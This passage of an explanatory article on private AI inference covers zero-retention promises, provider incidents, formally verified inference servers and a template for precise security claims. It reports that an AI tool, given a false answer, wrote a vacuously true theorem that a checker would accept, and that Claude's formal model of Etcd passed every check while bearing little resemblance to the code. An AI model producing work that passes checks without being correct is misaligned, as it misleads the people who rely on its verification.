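If u is 1 percent, this is about 5 percent for 300 stolen prompts but 90 percent for 10. A provider that stored prompts but never acted on them would set off no alarm, however many it kept.

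#### The providers' own accounts

Kang says that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, removed 125 endpoints as a consequence of these findings. An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model. The number is correct, but it isn't a count of broken promises. OpenRouter explains in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it withdrew ZDR status from providers that the researchers had flagged and, as a precaution, from additional endpoints. It also dropped three providers and reported no sign of a breach of its own systems.

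OpenRouter didn't name the three providers, but Miller says they are apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Miller points out that TEE providers are overrepresented, since Phala is one of the three and all TEE providers together handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. But one case isn't enough to tell whether TEE providers are more or less secure than others.

MiniMax's failure came from a security system, not an intruder. According to the Chinese summary of the company's 24 November statement, the system copied into a log links from some forwarded requests, including some that OpenRouter had marked as ZDR, and automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax turned the system off for the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from the log. It found no other disclosure of prompts or replies in the requests it examined. In the definition's terms, M(x) depended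 on the links in x, which D(x) didn't mention. Opening a private link can also reveal its contents to whoever opens it.

Kang mentions a further case, in which the software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contractual promise of ZDR.

Forwarding makes all these promises harder to rely on. A request sent through an intermediary often passes through several companies before it reaches the model, and each one can read the whole prompt and reply. Turning off training in an OpenRouter account excludes providers that train on prompts, but excluding those that store prompts requires a separate setting.

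#### What Kang's team proved

Kang's project, Confine, tries to replace the promise with proofs about the software inside a TEE. It has two designs. Verity is a service the team wrote for verification. Bastion, which the team developed with Intrinsic Technologies, covers an existing, unmodified program.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A purpose-built inference service | The executable compiled from llama2.c, a compact C program for running Llama 2 models |
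| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
| Verified property | A successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel | The program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |
| Memory after a request | Includes controls on the reuse of private memory | Not part of the stated property |
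| Main thing left to others | The hardware and the client's checks | The same, plus whatever reads the pipe |

Verity's property is stronger than memory safety. In Kang's example, a server handles Alice's medical record and then answers Bob. If the runtime reads leftover entries in the KV cache, Alice's record can affect Bob's reply even though every memory access is valid. Verity rules this out for successful replies.

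Bastion's property is narrower, but it holds for any weights. A poisoned model could still make llama2.c produce a misleading answer, but not save the clinic's notes to disk or send them to another address. Because the theorem is about the executable, users don't have to trust the C compiler either.

Even so, Bastion alone doesn't establish ZDR. The program that supplies the prompt could keep a copy, and so could the program that receives the reply through the pipe. A provider would need similar guarantees for those programs or have to list them as trusted.

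Side channels need separate attention in both designs. Verity's analysis includes leakage through computation and memory access, which a machine's owner can exploit by watching page faults. Power use, message sizes and probes on the memory bus are different channels, and the clinic would need a statement about each. Bastion's stated property covers files and output but not timing, so two runs could both satisfy it and take different amounts of time.

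Proofs like these still depend on the other conditions for using a TEE. The hardware has to report the right binary and link it to the right key, and the client has to check the report against a list of approved software before it sends anything. The models are also small. Qwen3-0.6B has about 0.6 billion weights, and llama2.c runs on an ordinary processor, not a GPU. A provider that serves a large model with vLLM can't rely on either theorem, because neither covers vLLM's code.

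### What "formally verified" leaves open

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), people must still judge whether the mathematical model matches the real program and whether the specification describes what they want.

When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced roughly the model in the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

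An example from mathematics shows how a specification can go wrong. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 5 = 45. Given the false claim that the answer is 51, an AI tool wrote this theorem:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

A theorem that assumes some natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5 is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists, and a checker will accept a proof of it. A provider could make a similar mistake by proving that customers' data stay separate "if no two requests share a batch". If its server always batches requests, the theorem would be true but would not show that the server keeps their data separate.

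*Conclusion*, the last chapter of the guide to the TorchLean framework, recommends that a statement of a result name the object, the semantics, the support and the property. The semantics specifies, for instance, whether the result is about real numbers or 32-bit ones. The support may be a program run, an accepted certificate, a theorem or an explicit assumption. If a result relies on a GPU kernel or a Python script that nobody has proved correct, the statement should mention it. "The classifier is robust" would become something like "Lean's checker accepted a certificate that this graph, evaluated with real numbers, keeps its label on these 318 images under changes of up to 0.02".

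A claim about a service needs to specify an attacker and a date. TorchLean's four items include neither because a theorem about a graph doesn't need them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

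Attackers can also exploit old software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts a retired enclave with a known flaw. If the key service still accepts that version, it releases the keys, and the attacker uses the flaw to read the data. When a claim has no expiry condition, old versions are more likely to remain accepted, because nobody has to decide when to reject them.

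### A template, and the provider's claim rewritten

These considerations suggest seven fields for a claim, which correspond to the general form of a security claim. The property is P, the attacker is the class C, the artifact is the system S, and the trusted parts are among the assumptions. Exclusions narrow C or P. Evidence gives reasons to believe the whole conditional, and the expiry condition limits how long those reasons hold.

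Suppose the provider of the two-customer server has used a compiled language to rewrite the table that assigns cache blocks, and has proved in Lean that the resulting machine code never gives a request a block that holds another customer's data. It has also used Küchler and colleagues' checker to show that the model's graph keeps requests apart, and has turned off cache sharing between customers. It has tested the GPU kernels and the scheduler but not verified them, and it doesn't use a TEE.

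| Field | What it should state | Entry for the two-customer server |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What stays true | For a fixed batch size, the text of a customer's reply doesn't depend on what other customers send |
| Attacker | What the attacker controls and sees | Another customer, who can send any request but sees only the text of their own replies |
| Artifact and version | Exactly what the claim covers | Release 4.2: fingerprints of the server binary, the compiled kernels and the model file, plus the GPU model and driver version |
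| Trusted parts | What must work although nobody has proved it | Scheduler, tokenizer, GPU kernels and their compiler, GPU, driver, operating system, Lean's proof checker, the definitions in the proof, and the provider's staff |
| Exclusions | What the claim doesn't cover | Timing and message sizes; the provider's own access; intruders on the server; physical attacks; outages; harmful or wrong answers from the model |
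| Evidence | What kind of support each part has | Proof for the cache table; automatic check of the graph at the listed array sizes; tests for the rest |
| Expiry | When to stop relying on it | Any change to the artifact, a newly reported flaw in a trusted part, or 1 March 2027, whichever comes first |

For its website, the provider could shorten this to something like the following:

"In release 4.2, our design keeps other customers' requests from affecting the text of your replies. We have proved this for the table that assigns cache memory, checked it for the model's graph, and tested it for the GPU code. We can read your prompts, and response times and message sizes may reveal information about your prompts. This statement expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if we change the release or learn of a relevant flaw."

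The revised claim replaces "private" with "separate from other customers" and uses "formally verified" to describe only one table. It is much less impressive than the original, but an expert could test every part of it. The clinic now knows that it still needs a contract or a TEE to keep its notes from the provider.

Adding a TEE would let the provider aim for a stronger property, that its own administrators can't read prompts. The attacker field would then include those administrators, and the trusted parts would also include the processor's maker, the key service and the client software that checks the attestation. The exclusions would matter more, because administrators can use side channels and physical attacks that ordinary customers can't.

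Other common words need similar treatment.

| Word | A version that could be true | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Named people can't learn named data | The hardware and software keep those people out; any leak through timing, sizes or memory accesses is either blocked or listed as an exclusion |
| Verified | A checked theorem holds for a named program | The mathematical model matches the program; the specification says what people want; the proof checker is sound; the compiler is correct if the theorem is about source code |
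| Memory-safe | No input makes the named code use memory outside its bounds or after release | The claim covers or trusts every library and GPU kernel that the code calls; the compiler preserves the checks; the hardware doesn't flip bits |
| Robust | For a given input, no change up to a stated size alters the label | The real attacker stays within that size; the certificate allows for the rounding of the runtime in use; the model and runtime haven't changed |
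| Zero retention | Nothing that remains after a request depends on its content, apart from listed exceptions | The promise binds every company that forwards the request; it covers caches, crash reports and security logs; no intruder makes a copy |

A chatbot's provider should be especially careful with "robust", since no such certificate rules out jailbreaks or prompt injection.

### Do long exclusion lists make a claim empty?

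A sceptical buyer might conclude that NVIDIA's exclusions make the claim worthless. They include vulnerable inference code, which let the intruder into NEAR AI, and logging by the application, which resembles what MiniMax's security system did. If a vendor excludes the most common failures, the list mainly helps the vendor after a breach. Murray and van Oorschot's comparison with insurance fine print applies here too.

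The vendor can answer that buyers learn from the list what they still have to secure. Someone who reads NVIDIA's list knows to review the inference code, set logging rules and find out who can enter the building. The ZDR promises came without such a list, and MiniMax's customers had no reason to expect that a security system would open their links. If MiniMax had been required to fill in an exclusions field, somebody might have noticed that the security system conflicted with the promise, and customers could have kept private links out of their prompts.

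A security claim is better judged by whether it rules out an attack that would otherwise work than by its number of exclusions. NVIDIA's claim does rule one out, because a host administrator can read a virtual machine's memory on an ordinary server, but the usual tools no longer allow this with confidential computing. The claim "our software is secure as long as it has no vulnerabilities" has only one exclusion, but it rules out no attacks.

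However, the vendor's answer depends on somebody acting on the list. Miller describes teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August, the company noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and the outside world. The reviewers missed the two flaws that completed the attack, but they had recorded the open routes about three months before the intruder used one. An exclusion is much more useful if the claim also names who has to deal with it.

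The clinic has neither the staff nor the access to do this work. Most inference providers' customers are probably in the same position, and for them the sceptic has a point. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the confidential details and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. Their four levels of assurance range from audits that rely heavily on the company's own information to audits that could rule out serious deception. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. For private inference, even basic audits are rare. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice build on, and of no bug bounty that covers these services.

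Until that changes, the clinic can buy directly from the company that runs the model to avoid intermediaries, and leave patients' names out of its prompts. It can also plant its own canary tokens and treat any use of one as a breach.
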